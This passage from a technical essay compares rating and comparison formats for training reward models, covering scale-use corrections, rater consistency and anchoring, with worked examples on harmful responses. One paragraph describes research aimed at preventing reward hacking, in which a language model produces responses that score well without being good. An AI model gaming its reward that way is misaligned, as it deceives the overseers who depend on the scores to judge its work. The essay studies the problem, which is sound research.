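Mixing puts all eight responses in the right order but doesn't recover the distances between them. The jump from 6 to 60 is the largest real difference but produces the smallest difference in score, 0.17, while the trivial step from 0 to 2 produces a difference of 0.43. Real raters' mistakes would help recover the distances. If raters often confused the four harmless responses with one another but never with the severe ones, the harmless scores would move closer together and the gap between the two groups would widen. Thurstone's method relies on the same kind of inconsistency.

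Mixed sets may also be easier to judge. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, responses to different requests differ more in quality on average than responses to the same request, and that raters therefore order them correctly more often. The proof doesn't account for the difficulty of comparing different kinds of harm.

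Random mixing works poorly when harm is rare. In a larger collection examined by Glenn and colleagues, 452 of 4,224 sentences showed workplace bias. About 64 percent of random sets of four would contain no biased sentence, but the rater would still have to call one the most biased. A developer can add more harmful items, but must first roughly judge each item to find them. Pukdee and colleagues tested a version of this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labelled for harmlessness. Their reward model became more accurate when they made low-scoring responses more common in the sets, and much less accurate when they made high-scoring ones more common. They measured only whether the model ordered pairs correctly.

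Another solution is to put the same reference items in many sets. If every set included a response with a known severity of 50, the rater would place the whole first batch below it and the whole second batch above it. Han and colleagues used a form of this to rank reviews. After the first set of four, they kept the most positive and most negative reviews and showed both again with each new pair, which sorted the new reviews into those above, between and below the two references. They then repeated the process within each group, and after three rounds they had 27 ordered groups. Glenn and colleagues warn that best-worst scores make sense only within the dataset that produced them, so adding a second dataset means judging the two together. Shared reference items could also link the two datasets with less work.

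Designers can also collect an absolute judgment alongside the forced one. Psychologists have tried this in simulations, as in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*. Q-sorts often already include a version of it. In *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, a study of UK flood protection, participants sorted 44 statements into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" piles before filling the quotas. The researchers note that a negative position on the final grid doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, since someone who agrees with nearly everything still has to put some statements at the bottom. The first piles do record whether the person agreed. A safety team could have raters sort responses into "acceptable", "unsure" and "unacceptable", keep those labels, and force a spread only within each pile.

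## Whether ratings and comparisons train the same reward model

To test the formats fairly, researchers need to collect ratings and comparisons of the same responses, then train a separate reward model on each format. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first direct test of this kind on language models. The ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60 percent of the time, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a choice, and they rarely favored opposite responses.

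### Thirteen raters and thirteen others

The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For the human part of the study, crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen people saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both responses and chose the better one or called them equal, an option they were told to use sparingly. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers for each item and treated the response with the higher rating as the winner. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

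| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6 percent of pairs. On another 45.0 percent, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, and on only 14.2 percent did they produce opposite preferences. When both formats produced a preference, it was for the same response about 66 percent of the time.

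Ratings and comparisons agreed with each other about as often as different people's comparisons did. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the agreement between formats in the table is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 percent. Neither figure is much better than guessing, since unrelated answers with the same shares of ties would score about 56 percent.

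Changing the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though. Combining three answers on each side removes some noise, so two panels using the same format should agree more often than one person and a panel. The format may therefore have had some effect, but the study can't separate it from differences between people, because no second panel repeated either task and nobody answered in both formats, whereas the specialists who judged Chinese paintings did.

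The rating scale made ties likely. About 80 percent of responses scored above 4, so most of them had one of only three scores. Bansal and colleagues also rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement among raters. If they did the same here, averages of 3⅔ and 4⅓ would both have become 4 and counted as a tie. When the two formats picked opposite winners, the responses' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the formats agreed. One would expect a smaller difference if many reversals were noise.

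Bansal and colleagues think raters also pay attention to different qualities in each format. They collected another set of ratings with the two responses side by side, and these disagreed with the original ratings on 58 percent of pairs. Seeing both responses may have changed what people noticed, but unreliable ratings could also explain the disagreement.

Some participants also explained their answers. One request asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Both responses broke these rules. People who rated them separately gave the longer one a 2, mostly for this reason, and the shorter one a 4. But two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer one, and one of them liked that it had made "a riddle out of it". The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense responses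 and people making comparisons favouring accuracy, so this example is a poor basis for generalising. It does show how someone choosing between two responses can ignore a rule that both have broken, and the same could happen when both responses are unsafe.

### The judge's format affects the winner

Bansal and colleagues had too little human feedback to train a reward model, so they used GPT-3.5 to generate 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons of Alpaca's responses. They trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They had to exclude ties, which made up nearly half of the comparisons, from the second model's training data.

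Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new requests. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
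| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each reward model beat the other when people judged in the format it was trained on. But the advantage was 5.9 points under comparisons and only 0.7 points, or about four of 553 requests, under ratings. The human results are therefore much better evidence of a matching-format advantage for the model trained on comparisons than for the one trained on ratings.

The results were more even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In one check with a smaller reward model, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss for both sets of labels. When contests were judged by comparison, the model trained on real comparisons won 47.3 percent and the model trained on converted ratings won 45 percent. When contests were judged by ratings, they won 42 and 46 percent respectively. Because both models used the same loss, the difference must come at least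 partly from the labels. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied those labels, so any quirk in how it rates or compares responses would have affected both the training and the test.

These results make it hard to find a neutral test. RewardBench, for example, consists entirely of pairs.

### The same raters, one question after the other

For HelpSteer2-Preference, the same people rated two responses and then compared them, which gave Wang and colleagues the matched human data that earlier research lacked. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90, a far closer match than any in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The procedure probably explains some of this agreement, since a rater who has just given two responses a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Raters could also see both responses while rating them, so the dataset can't show what happens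 when people rate a response on its own.

The comparisons still seemed to add information, since raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But the ban on ties and the rule of keeping only the three closest answers may have exaggerated this consistency. If two responses are equally good and every rater guesses which is slightly better, the dataset will record a unanimous slight preference that no rater held whenever at least three guesses match. This happens 25 percent of the time with three raters, 62.5 percent with four, and always with five.

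The rules can also hide a real preference. If two raters find the first response slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average is −⅓, which rounds to zero. The pair would then be among the 22 percent that Wang and colleagues excluded, although a majority vote would have chosen the first response. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

All the reward models started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench items that each reward model got right. Only the margin and scaled losses use the strength of a preference.

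| Training | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| The same, with weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information in the answers, because the scores were so close (93.0 and 92.7). Plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores the strength of preferences, scored 1.5 points lower than regression.

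Small differences in this table mean little. RewardBench has 2,985 items, which gives each overall score a standard error of about half a point. For each method, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model per rate, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. The training data also differed. Regression made two passes through the ratings, including those for pairs that the comparison data excluded, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the filtered pairs.

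The filtering itself improved the scores. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which raters differed widely, the score of 93.7 in the table fell to 92.7, and when they also used every rater's answer instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. But each RewardBench item has one correct answer, so the benchmark can't show whether filtering removed useful information about cases where people reasonably disagree.

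### Refusal against compliance

The gap between regression and plain Bradley-Terry was widest on safety, where the Bradley-Terry model erred on 9.5 percent of items and the regression model on 5.4 percent. This is weak evidence for using ratings in safety work, because the raters had judged no unsafe content. The reward models' ability to recognize danger came mostly from Llama, which scored 82.8 on the safety items without any of this training. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss also closed the gap, using the same comparisons from raters.

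The test also reveals very little about severity, because a reward model only has to score each refusal above the compliant response to pass. Suppose one user asks for help with a fraudulent email, another with an overdose and a third with a mass poisoning. The table shows the scores that three reward models might give.

| | Any refusal | Helps with fraud | Helps with overdose | Helps with mass poisoning | Items correct |
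|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Second model | 2 | 1 | −3 | −10 | 3 of 3 |
| Third model | 2 | −10 | −3 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

Only the second model's scores reflect how harmful the responses are. The third gives the more harmful responses higher scores than the less harmful ones, but it also gets every item right. A perfect score would show that a reward model scores refusals above these responses. A language model trained with the third one would still be penalized less for helping with a mass poisoning than for helping with fraud.

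Such items also differ from the choice between responses B and C in the paracetamol example, where neither response is a refusal and the important question is how much worse C is. To test that, a benchmark would need pairs of harmful responses whose relative severity people had already judged.

### A larger gap on smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the test with 40 smaller language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons, so the requests and responses again came from the same collection. Regression won by a wide margin, scoring higher on RewardBench for 15 of the 16 models from Microsoft, Google, Meta and 01.AI, with an average lead of about 13 points across all 16.

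| Starting model | Regression | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues say the gap is much smaller for stronger models, but their example, Gemma-2-9B, has a gap of 15.8 points, which is larger than the average for those 16 models. The much smaller gap that Wang and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter model is better evidence that size affects the gap, though their training settings also differed.

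The Bradley-Terry scores are suspiciously low, with several models scoring little better than the 50 or so expected from guessing. Some of these models may have needed more training. One pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 gives about 106 updates, whereas two passes through roughly 20,000 rated responses give about 600.

The regression models also had more information. They learned from five ratings of each response, covering helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so each pair supplied ten numbers instead of one choice. Ahrabian and colleagues then combined the five predicted ratings into a single score, using the weights whose scores best matched a held-out set of human comparisons, so the regression models benefited from both kinds of answer. The results give a team that can collect only a few thousand judgments a good reason to ask for several ratings, but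 they don't show that one rating teaches a reward model more than one comparison.

### When the comparisons start as ratings

Developers who have ratings but want to use the Bradley-Terry loss often convert the ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, for example, contains GPT-4's ratings of four responses to each of 64,000 requests. For each request, later researchers labelled the response with the highest average rating "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected".

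Wang and colleagues tested whether such pairs can replace real comparisons. They started with the regression model that had scored 93.0 on RewardBench and trained it further with the scaled loss. Real comparisons raised its score to 93.7, while pairs made from the original ratings lowered it slightly to 92.9. This suggests that the real comparisons contained more than the guesses and rounding described above.

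The difference was larger when they trained a language model directly, by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses against those of GPT-4, the version trained on real comparisons scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6. The original model scored 38.1, so training on the converted ratings made it worse. But this benchmark also uses comparisons, so it may favour training on them, as in the tests by Bansal and colleagues.

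Researchers still commonly convert ratings into comparisons when ratings are all they have. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists each rated five AI-generated hypotheses, and the researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairs. Their best reward model predicted the higher-rated hypothesis about 61 percent of the time. Leaving out ties during training raised accuracy. But the test pairs contained no ties either, so a model could score two hypotheses far apart without losing accuracy, even if a scientist considered them equally good.

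### Training on both

The highest-scoring model in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments was trained on ratings first and comparisons second. Wang and colleagues then moved its weights further in the direction that the second stage had taken them, choosing the distance after trying nearly thirty settings. The order mattered, since training on comparisons first and ratings second reached only 92.2.

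The second stage improved the ranking but changed the meaning of the scores. After training on ratings, a score of 0 meant a response was not helpful and 4 meant it was perfectly helpful. The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold and Bradley-Terry models for training a language model. A safety team that chose the model with the highest benchmark score would lose the fixed scale that a filter needs.

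In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs, one on comparisons and the other on the five HelpSteer2 ratings, by minimising the sum of the two losses. They kept only rated responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added new judgments but no new text.

They aimed to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model finds responses that score well without being good. They tested the reward models on requests unlike those in the training data and used a larger reward model to estimate the true quality of the results. The network with two outputs did better than one trained only on comparisons, and better than averaging the scores of two separate models, one for each format. Its comparison output alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs, which suggests that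 the ratings had improved the part of the network that the two outputs share.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high comparison score guarantees a minimum average rating:

average predicted rating ≥ c × comparison score − ε

The constants c and ε depend on the data and the network. The proof assumes that the network's internal features are bounded, which limits both scores. A large enough ε would therefore make the inequality true for any c, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. The guarantee applies to the average of the five ratings, none of which measures harm.

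## How differences in scale use reach the reward model

When two raters agree about a response but express their view with different numbers, a regression reward model treats the gap between the numbers as a fact about the response. The simplest description of how raters differ is

rating = offset + slope × judgment + noise

The judgment is how severe the rater thinks the response is. Each rater has their own offset, which moves all of their ratings up or down, and slope, which stretches or compresses them. The noise varies from one answer to the next.

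A straight line describes these habits well. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online workers to answer questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions, such as how dark a circle was, had the same true answer for everyone. Apart from random errors, each person's answers to these questions were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's. Roughly half of the variation in offsets and nearly 90 percent of the variation in slopes persisted over about seven weeks. About three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics, so a rater's habits when judging circles would predict much, but not all, of that rater's habits when judging harm.

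### Two raters who agree

Suppose Ana and Ben rate severity from 0 to 100 and privately agree on the severity, s, of every response. Ben reports s. Ana avoids the ends of the scale and reports 30 + 0.4s, so she gives a harmless response a 30 and the most severe response a 70.

| | True severity | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 80 | 62 | 80 | 71 |
| Second response | 65 | 56 | 65 | 60.5 |

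If only Ana rates the first response and only Ben rates the second, the dataset contains a 62 and a 65. A regression reward model that fits both ratings learns the wrong order, and a filter that blocks everything above 63 lets the more severe response through.

Random assignment reduces the problem because about half of the responses similar to the first one get Ana's numbers and half get Ben's. The model's predictions then move towards 71 and 60.5, which are in the right order. The error persists when developers assign raters by subject. They might reasonably send medical answers to clinicians and fraudulent emails to lawyers, and the reward model would then learn medical harm on the clinicians' scale and fraud on the lawyers' scale.

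The surest way to keep differences in scale use from distorting comparisons is to have every rater score every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how AI affects teams' creative decisions, four raters scored the same 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams because all four had scored every submission. Krippendorff's alpha was still close to zero, because it counts differences between raters' averages as disagreement. A developer who looked only at alpha might have thrown out usable data. The raters did agree only modestly about the teams, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 between their scores.

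Full overlap also preserves the order of the responses when slopes differ, as long as all the slopes are positive. The average of Ana's and Ben's ratings is 15 + 0.7s, which shrinks all the distances between responses by the same factor.

A design that needs fewer ratings has raters overlap on only some responses. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate two more responses, with severities of 20 and 90. Ana gives them 38 and 66, and Ben gives them 20 and 90. Ana's ratings rise by 28 points and Ben's by 70, so Ana's slope is 0.4 times Ben's, and the offset is 38 − 0.4 × 20 = 30. Ana's 62 for the first response therefore becomes (62 − 30)/0.4 = 80 on Ben's scale.

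The developer has to make this conversion, because shared responses don't help a reward model that trains on the raw ratings. The conversion also magnifies noise. A 5-point slip by Ana becomes a 12.5-point error on Ben's scale, so real raters need many more than two responses in common. Nor does the conversion establish which of them puts the line between acceptable and harmful in the right place.

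Examiners have the same problem when different people mark different scripts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, a standard solution from 1989:

log( chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1 ) = ability − difficulty − strictness − threshold of grade k

The formula puts the candidate's ability, the question's difficulty and the examiner's strictness on one scale. For a reward model, response quality would replace ability. Strictness works like an offset, but the formula has no slope, so it would correct for a rater who marks everything down but not for one who, like Ana, bunches ratings in the middle. An examiner's strictness can also change over time, so it needs checking more than once.

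### Standardising and what it erases

The quickest correction needs no shared responses. The developer standardises each rater:

standardised rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

If Ana and Ben rate the same responses, standardizing each rater's scores gives them identical scores, because subtracting the average removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the slope. If they rate different responses, standardizing works only if the two batches are equally severe on average and equally varied. Otherwise it hides real differences between the batches, such as one being harmless and the other lethal, as separate rankings do.

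Standardising also assumes that raters hold the same opinions. Suppose Ben and a pharmacist rate how dangerous three answers about medicines are, and both report their judgments exactly. Ben gives the answers 10, 20 and 30. The pharmacist, who notices dangerous interactions between the drugs, gives them 50, 70 and 90. After standardising, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, which removes the information that the pharmacist thought all three answers were at least moderately dangerous. Benjamin and colleagues object that standardising "confounds scale-use heterogeneity with true response heterogeneity". This is a serious fault for safety, because the developer wants to measure how harmful people find a response.

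Benjamin and colleagues instead estimate each person's offset and slope from the questions with a common true answer. If the pharmacist and Ben gave the same circle the same number, the difference between their safety ratings would probably be real. As a check, they showed that the correction strengthened the relationship between people's height in physical units and their rating of it from 0 to 100. But with only a few questions that have a common true answer, each person's corrected answer is biased and noisy, so they correct averages and correlations for whole groups. That would help a developer who wants to compare groups of raters more than one who needs a clean label for each response. Anchoring vignettes, in which people rate a described case, serve the same purpose, but people may not all read the case alike.

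Market researchers have a more elaborate method for ratings with only a few levels. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, model the opinion behind each answer as

opinion = average for the question + shift + stretch × personal deviation

Each respondent shifts and stretches their opinions by their own amount, and a set of boundaries shared by all respondents then turns the result into a category such as 7 out of 10. In a survey of customer satisfaction, correcting for these differences greatly changed the estimated correlations between answers. The corrected ratings also tracked actual purchases more closely than the originals did, which is a better outside check than most corrections have.

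However, the model estimates each person's shift and stretch from the same answers it corrects. Benjamin and colleagues therefore count it among the methods that can treat real opinions as habits of scale use. For example, a customer who likes everything about a company gives much the same answers as one who gives every company high marks. McCulloch and Rossi's *rscaleUsage*, a program that fits the model, also requires a table in which every respondent answers the same questions, and its documentation warns against using it with only a few questions. Most preference datasets have no such table, because each rater sees a different selection of responses.

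### Partial pooling

A developer who fits a separate slope and offset for each rater will get poor estimates for anyone with few ratings. Fitting one line for everybody avoids this but ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimate = w × rater's own value + (1 − w) × group's value

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values among raters (unrelated to the penalty weight τ in reinforcement learning), and V is the error variance of the estimate based only on this rater's answers. V shrinks as the rater gives more answers, so w rises towards 1. The method assumes that raters' true values follow roughly a bell curve around a common average, and that people with few ratings come from the same population as everyone else.

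Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this to reward models. The main data came from PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts the rater's ratings from the reward model's scores. This gives the rater's own slope and offset.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes differ, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the average variance due to noise. If the result is negative, use zero.
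4. Move each rater's slope towards the group's average with the weight w, then do the same for the offsets.

In PRISM, the variance of the offsets was 115.7, so a typical rater was about 11 points above or below the average. The noise in a single rating had a standard deviation of 23.5. For a rater with six ratings, V is 23.5²/6 = 92 and w is 0.56. If the offset estimated from those ratings is 20 points above the group's, the method reduces that difference to 11. With 50 ratings, w is 0.91 and the method reduces it to 18.

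Raj tested the predictions on held-out ratings from 1,394 raters who had each given at least six ratings. The table shows the root mean squared error in rating points.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores, uncorrected | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling cut the error by 8.58 percent compared with fitting one line to all raters. Fitting a separate line to each rater without pooling cut it by 7.02 percent, so most of the benefit came from treating raters separately. Even the best predictions were typically off by 23 points, which means scale use explains only a small part of why individual ratings are hard to predict.

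On PluriHarms, a dataset of 15,000 harm ratings, the gain was 9.66 percent. A hundred people rated 150 prompts, so each person apparently rated every prompt. If the variances are similar to those in PRISM, w for the offsets would be above 0.95, and the group's average would hardly affect the result. With that much overlap, the average rating for each prompt already avoided the error in the Ana and Ben example, so the gain came from predicting each person's ratings.

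PEBS also applies its correction after training and leaves the original reward model unchanged, so a model trained on Ana's 62 and Ben's 65 would keep the wrong order. Raj's model for PRISM avoided this problem by learning from comparisons. Its scores also account for which responses each rater saw, which standardising does not do. But a high offset could still mean either that a rater uses numbers generously or that they sincerely think more highly of the responses. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the rater's next answer, but it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to subtract the offset as an error.

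### What the correction can change

PEBS can't improve a reward model's accuracy on pairs, because multiplying both scores in a rater's pair by the same positive slope and adding the same offset leaves them in the same order. In PRISM, accuracy was 68.34 percent both with a single line fitted to all raters and with partial pooling, although one rater's slope came out slightly negative. Best-of-N sampling also picks the same response. A benchmark such as RewardBench would therefore show no benefit, even if the correction brought every score closer to the raters' own numbers.

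Differences in scale use can change which responses a threshold blocks. Suppose a reward model correctly scores the severity of two responses as 65 and 80, and a developer wants to block anything a rater would put above 60. On Ana's line the scores become 56 and 62, so the filter blocks only the second response, while on Ben's line both scores are above 60 and it blocks both.

The slope multiplies the gap between two scores, so it can also change the size of a loss. A gap of 2 gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13, but a slope of 0.4 shrinks the gap to 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.37. The slope also affects language model training. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about seven. Shrinking the gap to 0.4 reduces that factor to 2.2.

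On held-out pairs from PRISM, the correction lowered the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7 percent, but the median change was close to zero. Raj traces the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when one person compares two responses, so the slopes must have produced the improvement, even if it appeared mainly among those raters.

Retraining removes the restriction on pair accuracy. Raj used corrected scores to relabel the training pairs and trained two language models on them by direct preference optimisation. Accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for the other, though the 8.8-point gain comes from a single training run.

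### How much of the gain needs a reward model

Raj also corrected the offsets and slopes separately. In PRISM, correcting the offsets alone produced 7.46 points of the 8.58-percentage-point gain, and this part appears even after shuffling the reward model's scores among the responses. Ana's average rating of 50 predicts her next rating well, whatever the response. Only about one percentage point of the gain depended on the reward model being informative.

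For the harm ratings, by contrast, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made the predictions worse than using one line for everyone. Only correcting both improved them, and Raj concludes that both corrections are necessary. This result also means that the breakdown for PRISM may not apply to safety data.

The gain was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.55 percent when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones. It was 5.88 percent when whole conversations were new, compared with 8.13 percent for another method that sorts raters into learned types.

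Predictions got worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1 percent). Partial pooling pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is wrong for anyone whose habits really are unusual. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where rare views matter. With about three ratings per person, partial pooling did worse than a single line for everyone. It did better from five ratings onwards, whereas separate lines for each person needed twenty to match the single line.

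Before using the method on a new dataset, a developer can run a small pilot and estimate the gain from a formula. The formula came within 0.2 percentage points of the true gain on four datasets. But on MultiPref, where people give graded comparisons on a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 18 percent and the actual gain was 0.5 percent. The formula assumes that differences follow a bell curve, which they don't when people choose from a few ordered categories.

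The largest failures occurred on HelpSteer2, where the correction was applied to differences between qualities rather than between people. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. Among reward models trained on coherence, the correction cut the error by 42 percent for one based on Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171 percent for Llama-3-8B and 110 percent for Yi-1.5-34B. The last two models gave every response nearly the same score, which makes a fitted slope unreliable. Developers should check that a model's scores vary enough before correcting them.

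### Raters who choose less consistently

Comparisons remove the offset, but some people choose more consistently than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a factor, k, that multiplies the difference in reward:

chance of the choice = σ( k × ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) )

When the true difference between two responses is 1, a rater with a k of 2 picks the better response 88 percent of the time, and one with a k of 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. A rater with a k of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative k tends to pick the worse response. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets k to 1 for every rater.

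This is called the scale heterogeneity model. In research on consumer choice, "scale" refers to the amount of random error (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016, *Discrete choice models*), not to the numbers on a questionnaire. For example, Ana's ratings cover only 40 points, but she might still pick the safer response every time.

Differences in consistency can distort distances just as differences in slope do. Suppose a careful specialist judges medical pairs with a k of 2, a tired crowdworker judges fraud pairs with a k of 0.5, and the true difference is 1 in both subjects. A plain Bradley-Terry model fits a difference of 2 for medicine and 0.5 for fraud. It orders both pairs correctly but makes the medical difference look four times as large as the fraud difference.

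Correcting this requires an assumption, because doubling every k and halving every difference in reward would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun fix part of the formula for k in advance. They then alternate between improving the reward model with k held constant and improving k with the reward model held constant. In simulations with 200 to 600 choices, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true values about 95 percent of the time. However, the simulated raters followed the formula exactly.

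They also use the intervals to make best-of-N sampling more cautious, which a safety team might well prefer. Their version returns the response with the highest lower bound, so a score of 2.5 ± 0.5 beats a score of 3 ± 2.

In their model, k depends on facts about the rater, such as age or education, so two people with the same background get the same k. Such facts may predict k poorly. When Raj compared the slopes and offsets in PRISM with six personal characteristics, only gender was reliably related, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in offsets. Consistency in choosing is a different habit from scale use, but age and education probably don't predict it much better.

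The model can also treat dissent as error. Liu, Lu and Sun describe a k of zero or less as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". A group of raters who sincerely believe that withholding dosing advice does more harm than giving it would often disagree with the majority, and the model could give them a negative k. It would then count each of their choices as evidence for the response they rejected, whereas standardising only removes the pharmacist's opinion.

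### When the scale runs out

All the corrections for ratings work only if a rater gives different responses different ratings. Suppose a rater scores a response of severity s as 50 + 3 × (s − 50), cut off at 0 and 100. Every response with a severity above 67 gets 100, and no formula can recover which of them was worst. Psychologists call a strong preference for the ends of a scale extreme responding, and one of the specialists who judged Chinese paintings showed it clearly.

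Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger pattern in *IntelliAsk*, which trains a reward model to judge the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. They began by rating effort, evidence and grounding from 1 to 5. A quarter of the way through, over 85 percent of the ratings were a 1 or a 5, so they switched to yes-or-no labels. The raters were the paper's own authors, who presumably understood the criteria, so careless use of the scale is an unlikely explanation. Whether a question refers to specific content in a paper may be close to a yes-or-no matter. The reward model adds its three yes-or-no predictions into a score from 0 to 3, which recovers some sense of degree from the yes-or-no labels.

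Severity is less likely to divide so neatly, and raters may need more grades at the end of the scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let eight participants use as many grades as they liked to rate short videos of simulated robots. If a clip was worse than anything they had put in the lowest grade, they could add a new grade below it. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades. With this method, a safety rater who had given response C the lowest grade could add a lower one for the response that recommended whisky.

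To train on such answers, the researchers draw one clip from each of a participant's grades, rank the clips by predicted reward, and compare the ranks with the grades:

loss = average of (predicted rank − grade)²

If three clips have grades of 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The loss depends only on the order of the grades, so the participant's slope and offset don't affect it, and neither do unequal steps between grades. Robots trained with these reward models did better on both tasks than robots trained with an older method that needs fixed boundaries between grades. In the hopping task, their average true reward was 1,410, compared with 724 for the older method.

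Some participants put only one clip in a grade, and that clip then appeared in every training step. If raters were grading responses for safety, a single response graded catastrophic would therefore have a lot of influence, which is useful if the grade is right but damaging if the rater misclicked.

Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to decide whether the third grade on one person's four-grade scale matched the eighth on another's twelve-grade scale. A developer who wants one reward model for everyone could compute the loss separately on each rater's answers and add up the results. That would combine the raters' rankings without mixing their scales, but the reward model would no longer learn any rater's cutoff for acceptability from the grades.

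## Whether anchors steady a scale or bias it

An anchor is a reference point that affects how raters use a scale. Developers supply some anchors on purpose, by defining each rating or showing an example of it. Raters also pick up anchors by accident, from the previous response, the mix of responses in a batch, or an answer that a language model has already filled in. If the anchor is the same for every response, the ratings shift together, and the developer can allow for the shift when choosing a threshold. If the anchor varies between responses, equally harmful responses get different ratings, and a reward model may learn to treat them as differing in harm.

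### The same response in two batches

The psychologist Allen Parducci described the effect of a batch with range-frequency theory. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets it out, the judgment of an item on a scale from 0 to 1 is

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the batch. F is its percentile rank, which in the example below is the share of the other items below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and Parducci uses 0.5 in his example.

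Suppose a rater scores harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and sees eleven responses at a time. Their true severities are

- mild batch: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50, 75, 100
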